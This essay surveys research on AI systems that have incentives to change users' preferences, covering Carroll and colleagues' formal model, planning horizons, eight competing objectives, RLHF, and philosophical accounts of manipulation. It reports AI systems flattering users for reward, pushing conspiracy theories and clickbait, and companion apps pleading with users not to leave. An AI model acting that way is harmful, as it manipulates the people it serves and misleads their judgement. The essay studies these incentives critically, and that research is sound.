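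An assistant could ask the smoker on several occasions, some just before a cigarette and some just after, whether she wants help to quit, varying the wording each time. If she keeps saying yes, that is a much better reason to leave cigarettes off the list than one remark made in front of her doctor. If her answers vary, the assistant could let her decide each week instead of assuming that her calmest answer is the true one. Either way, the questions might affect her answers. If the assistant asks every day, she may come to want to quit more, or may get so tired of being asked that she decides she is happy as a smoker.

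## Theory: optimising for preferences that the system can change

If developers reward the smoker's assistant for satisfying her, it might also get more reward by changing what satisfies her than by serving the wish she started with.

Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example of Alice and her fast food, built a mathematical model of this problem. Standard reinforcement learning scores every step with a single reward function, but their model has a separate one for each state of mind the person could be in. The system's actions can change that state. A state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because all of them affect how someone rates a system's behaviour. Each reward function can also score steps taken while the person is in a different state of mind. For example, a sober man can say what his friends should do if he gets drunk and asks for his car keys.

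### How influence can pay

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. Bob currently gives being shown a conspiracy theory a score of −100, and he wants the system to avoid showing him any, even if he later comes to believe in them. Once he is a believer, he gives each one a score of +100.

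Suppose doing nothing scores 0, and the system adds up Bob's reactions as they happen. If it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, its total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Influencing Bob therefore scores higher than doing nothing from the third step on, and the advantage grows the further ahead the system plans.

Even if Bob dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist so much that he gave a score of −1,000, influencing him would still produce a higher total score from the twelfth step. He would have to lower his score every time the horizon got longer, and the believer could respond by raising his. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never end. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which philosophers and economists dispute.

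Adding up reactions can even favour an action that the person never wants. In another of the paper's examples, a person has two states of mind, which one could think of as an ordinary mood and an elated one. In the ordinary mood she scores being left alone at 5 and a certain action at 0. In the elated mood she scores them at 25 and 20. She would rather be left alone in either mood, but the action makes her elated. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points, while acting twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect her wish to be left alone because she has it in both moods, though some would say that she is better off elated.

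### Measuring influence against doing nothing

People's preferences change even without AI, so Carroll and colleagues compare what happens under a system with what would have happened if it had done nothing. A policy influences someone if it makes their states of mind develop differently from this baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every optimal policy under it influences the person.

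This definition includes side effects. An objective that never refers to anyone's preferences can still create an influence incentive if everything that scores well happens to change them. The definition also includes good influence, since a maths tutor whose pupils come to enjoy maths may have an influence incentive too. Finding such an incentive is a reason to examine a system more closely, but it doesn't prove that the system manipulates anyone.

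The baseline can be hard to define. A news feed has to show something, so it has no obvious way to do nothing. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by readers' votes would probably show it. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Why a shorter horizon is no cure

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about systems that add up people's reactions as they happen. It covers cases with two states of mind, where actions have predictable results and the person can't change back. If the system can score more per step in the long run with the changed person than it ever could with the unchanged one, every optimal policy changes the person, provided the horizon is long enough. For example, if a change loses 1,000 points but then brings in one extra point per step, the system makes up the loss after about 1,000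 steps. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, although the same arithmetic applies.

Clickbait shows a problem with planning only one step ahead, even though the argument so far seems to favour it. Suppose a reader scores an honest headline at 8 and a clickbait headline at 10, but clickbait disillusions him so much that he scores everything afterwards at 3. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait earns 13 points and starting with an honest headline earns at least 16, so a system that looks further ahead starts with the honest headline. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also reward a system for building up a compulsive habit, which it can't do in one step. Whether real recommender systems have learned such strategies is still an open question.

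Either shortening or lengthening the horizon may lead a system to influence preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, the best policy influences preferences when the horizon is six to 15 steps, but not when it is shorter or longer.

Developers may also misjudge how far ahead their system effectively plans. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the viewer's whole session will last. If its developers keep retraining it on sessions it has already shaped, and its predictions are accurate enough, its choices will approach those of a system that plans the whole session, even though choosing one video at a time looks short-sighted.

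### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Since the horizon doesn't solve the problem, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in which of a person's states of mind is used to judge outcomes. The table applies them to Bob and two other people. Derek is the man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but after exercising she wants them, even for days when she is tired. The results assume that Bob starts in his natural state and, except under the myopic objective, that the system plans at least three steps ahead.

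| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The present self at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Myopic | The present self, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Final | The self at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Nudges her |
| Initial | The self at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
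| Natural shifts | The self that would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time | The present self, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged | One self chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

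**The present self.** The case for the real-time objective is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Recommender systems trained to maximise total engagement roughly follow this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time. But the system can earn more reward by changing the user's preferences so that they click more, as it does with Bob. The myopic objective removes this incentive by ignoring all future rewards. It still permits clickbait, and a system following it would encourage Derek because he likes the encouragement today. Such a system is also less useful, because if it considers only the reward for its next reply, it has no reason to ask a tedious question now to give better advice later.

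**The final self.** One reason to use the final self's preferences is that people are often better at judging an experience once it is over. But the system can change those preferences throughout the interaction. If Bob ends up a believer, only the believer's score of +100 counts, so the system has an incentive to convert him even when it acts just once.

Optimising only for a user's initial preferences can still give a system a reason to influence him, even though those preferences may be the ones that need to change. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the start and then begins to have doubts, the best policy under this objective is to draw him back in. This is an example of lock-in. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned what a patient wanted on the first day might go on encouraging his unhealthy patterns of thought after he had begun to question them. Asking him again every month might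 not help, because a patient who hasn't been allowed to change will probably give the same answer.

A system that optimises for a person's initial preferences can also end up changing those preferences. In one example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. That outcome scores 0 under his original preferences, up from −1, but −5 under his new, anxious preferences.

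**The uninfluenced self.** The natural-shifts objective uses the judgements a person would have made at each point if the system had done nothing. Unlike the initial objective, it allows people to mature, but it can't count improvements in their judgement that only the system could bring about. It also doesn't help Derek, because he would have kept dreaming of poetry without the system, so that dream remains the standard. The constrained objective maximises people's satisfaction at each moment but forbids the system to alter how their preferences develop. This rule protects Derek, but it also stops the system from helping almost anyone. For example, a tutor can hardly teach its pupils if it may not affect what they come to enjoy.

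**A privileged self.** Developers could decide that one particular self is right, such as Alice on a calm day with all the facts. Evans and colleagues tried something similar when they attempted to remove temptation from the donut-shop choices. A more ambitious version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), which is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The objective may work well if the chosen self is the right one, but someone has to choose it, and developers can't ask a fully informed version of a person what they want. Even a carefully chosen self may not foresee the effects of getting its way, as when a developer picks the ambitious Derek and he becomes a miserable poet.

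**Every possible self.** Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. It also rules out a policy if another allowed policy would be better for one self and no worse for the others. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think staying undecided would be worst, so the assistant may argue for either career.

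Such agreement is rare. The natural Bob and the tired Diana each block any influence, and a patient's craving self could block help with giving up heroin. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that doing nothing always passes the test, so in practice the rule would often recommend it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative. They suggest that if none of a system's possible actions would be welcome to every self, its developers might consider whether to build it at all.

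ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In the paper's results, it lets the assistant frighten Charlie. Each version of Charlie, however worried he is, would rather drink two units than one. None of them objects to the worry, because each treats his own level of worry as given and judges only how much he drinks. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that people in their model can't directly score a change from one state of mind to another, so Charlie can't say that he would like to drink more but not if it means becoming anxious.

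### Which objective RLHF resembles

Ordinary RLHF resembles either the final objective or the myopic one, depending on what counts as a step. If each word or part of a word is a step, it resembles the final objective, because annotators judge an answer after reading all of it. By then, flattery, a confident tone or a convenient omission may have swayed them. If each reply is a step, RLHF resembles the myopic objective, because developers usually train the model to do well on its next reply rather than on the whole conversation.

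Training on longer conversations would change the objective that the system optimises. If users rated every reply and training maximised the total, the system would optimise something close to the real-time objective. If users gave a single rating at the end, it would optimise something closer to the final objective. If developers learned a user's preferences at the start and then trained on long simulated conversations, the system would serve those initial preferences and could keep them from changing.

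These comparisons are approximate because they assume, for example, that the system can tell what state of mind a person was in when giving each rating. Real preference data mix the judgements of many people in many moods. Without such assumptions, Carroll and colleagues say, the closest match is the privileged objective, where the privileged self is a composite that nobody chose. The raters are also often paid annotators rather than users, so training directly rewards swaying the annotators, which affects users if the same things sway them.

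### The same scores with opposite verdicts

Carroll and colleagues gave Bob's and Diana's cases the same mathematical structure, in which the person objects to the influence beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. Yet many people would forgive a system for getting Diana off the couch, but few would forgive it for converting Bob. Any rule based only on the scores and on how each action changes them must treat the two cases alike. Something else must make the difference, and an obvious candidate is how the change comes about.

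Philosophers who study nudges have tried to judge them by what the person nudged thinks of them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if the person feels better off after it, which would allow Diana's nudge but also Bob's conversion. Richard Pettigrew proposes a stricter test, that people should approve both before and after. This rules out Bob's conversion, but it also seems to rule out the nudge that Diana will be grateful for. However, Pettigrew lets people give weight to what they value at other times, so Diana might approve even while tired if she remembered how she usually feels after a run.

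Accounts of manipulation look instead at how the influence works. *Online Manipulation* (2018), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as deliberately influencing people's decisions by exploiting a weakness, in a way that they aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Primary-school teaching is a difficult case for the requirement that the influence be hidden. A teacher who turns reading into a game hopes that the children will come to love books. Six-year-olds don't notice this and couldn't easily work it out, but most parents would be delighted. This may be acceptable because parents and school inspectors can see what she is doing. A similar rule for an AI tutor would let someone who represents the pupil inspect its methods. Manipulation doesn't seem to require hiddenness either, since a companion app can openly send messages begging a user not to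 leave.

The concept of intent is harder to apply to AI. Nobody seems to have planned for OpenAI's April 2025 update to make GPT-4o flatter its users, so if manipulation requires a human plan, those users weren't manipulated. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Hal Ashton and David Krueger suggest asking whether a system behaves as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Researchers could test this experimentally by checking whether a model flatters people more when flattery would earn it more reward, as one model trained on simulated users did. They wouldn't have to settle whether a language model can intend anything.

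Manipulation doesn't seem to require harm, though some accounts say it does. If Charlie's assistant exaggerated the dangers of dehydration until he drank as much as his doctor recommended, he would be healthier, but the assistant would still have tricked him. Harm may still be a sensible condition for a legal ban, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, because regulators can't pursue every exaggeration. But to decide whether Charlie was harmed, a regulator would have to choose between the calm Charlie's judgement and the anxious Charlie's, which is the same choice the designers of the eight objectives face.

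Another idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. This fits many cases, but it also seems to make exposure therapy manipulative. In this therapy, a woman who is afraid of dogs spends time near a friendly one until the fear fades. She already knew the dog was harmless, so no argument removed her fear. The therapy is presumably acceptable because she used her reasoning to choose it and can stop whenever she likes. Diana's trainer could be acceptable for the same reasons if she signed up for it on a good day, knowing that it would pester her on bad ones, whereas Bob never agreed to anything like that.

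This kind of advance agreement seems the best way to tell Diana's case from Bob's, but it depends on people foreseeing what they are agreeing to. Someone who downloads a companion chatbot out of curiosity may have no idea how attached she will become to it.

### Judging an AI system by its role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for most AI systems. They say that people construct their preferences from reasons and values that can't always be put on one scale. A woman may have no idea how many evenings with her children a promotion is worth, but a reward function has to assign an exchange rate. They would keep reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs. Otherwise, they want AI systems to meet standards that suit their social role and are negotiated by everyone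 with a stake in the system.

This could remove some influence incentives. If developers judge a tutoring system by whether its pupils can solve new problems, making the pupils easier to please does not improve its rating. Alice's assistant would have to act as a good human assistant would. It might remind her of her earlier request, ask what had changed, and order the burger if she still wanted it. It would not have spent the previous weeks persuading her to worry less about her health.

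But someone still has to judge whether a system meets the standard. If annotators decide which of two replies a good adviser would give, they may still choose the flattering one, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described flattering models as objective and fair. Standards based on results, such as whether a pupil solves a problem, are safer because they depend less on annotators' opinions, but they are harder to find for a system that people confide in about their marriages.

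People will also disagree about what a role requires. The company behind a companion app could say that a devoted companion naturally hates goodbyes, and so begs users to stay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose involving everyone affected, which might include the users' families as well as the company. Users may be the hardest to consult, because those most attached to the app could be the most eager to keep the begging.

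### Setting limits on how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran keep people's wellbeing as the goal but limit how a system may change them in pursuing it. They divide preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and general values. A system may do whatever it estimates will improve a person's wellbeing, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it must not cause too much conflict between these layers.
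- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not regret the outcome much when looking back at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** it may shift preferences only so far and so fast compared with a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences.
- **Empowerment:** when it is unsure what a person wants, it should keep their options open.

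The constraints on coherence and endorsement would do little to stop capture. Once the assistant has soothed Alice, her preferences are coherent, because she no longer wants to eat well and feels no conflict when she orders a burger. She also endorses the outcome, as Bob does once he is a believer. The limits on influence and factual error protect them better. Bob's conversion is large and sudden, and it depends on his coming to hold false beliefs. These limits would protect Alice from an assistant that tells her fast food is harmless, but perhaps not from one that truthfully tells her every night that one more burger won't make much difference.

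A fixed limit on influence would eventually rule out a lasting cure for addiction, because Kanwal and Tran's formula adds up the distance between a person's preferences and the baseline at every step. Suppose an assistant helps a woman stop wanting cigarettes, which puts her preferences five points away from where they would have been without it. If each step is a week, the total is 100 after 20 weeks and 260 after a year, and it keeps growing for as long as her recovery lasts.

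A different baseline could fix this. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. They suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no teaching, and one could compare the smoker's assistant with a good counsellor. But a developer who chooses the counsellor has already decided that the woman ought to quit. The proposal, which Kanwal and Tran present as a starting point, is also far from ready for developers to use, because it leaves open how to measure each layer of preference and where to set the limits.

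### The charge of paternalism

Critics could say that both proposals let someone else decide what is good for Alice, either a committee that defines an assistant's role or a developer who decides how far her tastes may move. Kanwal and Tran reply that a system people use every day will shape what they want whether or not anyone plans it. They add that society already accepts some deliberate shaping. Schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, public health campaigns try to make smoking less appealing, and doctors distinguish a patient's autonomous wishes from those produced by coercion or illness.

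The first part of this reply is sound, but it doesn't follow that a company may choose the direction. Schools answer to parents and elected governments, and a patient whose doctors say he can't decide for himself can usually challenge that judgment. Someone whose chatbot has been nudging her toward a healthier life may not know there is anything to challenge. Kanwal and Tran want stricter requirements for systems with more influence over people, which would help if outsiders could enforce them.

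A better reply is that most of these rules restrict the system, not the person. A rule against lulling Alice into ignoring her health leaves her free to order a burger every night. Paternalism starts when the assistant refuses the order, or influences her until she no longer wants it. Even then, she has a complaint only if she never asked for this, and she did. But she has now asked for the opposite, and neither proposal includes a rule for how long her first request should bind her.

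Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from how people help one another acceptably without any theory of whose judgement should count. A friend in the assistant's place would probably ask Alice whether she was sure, and then go with her for the burger. Unlike the assistant, the friend would also see how she felt about it the next day and would not have been trained on her approval.
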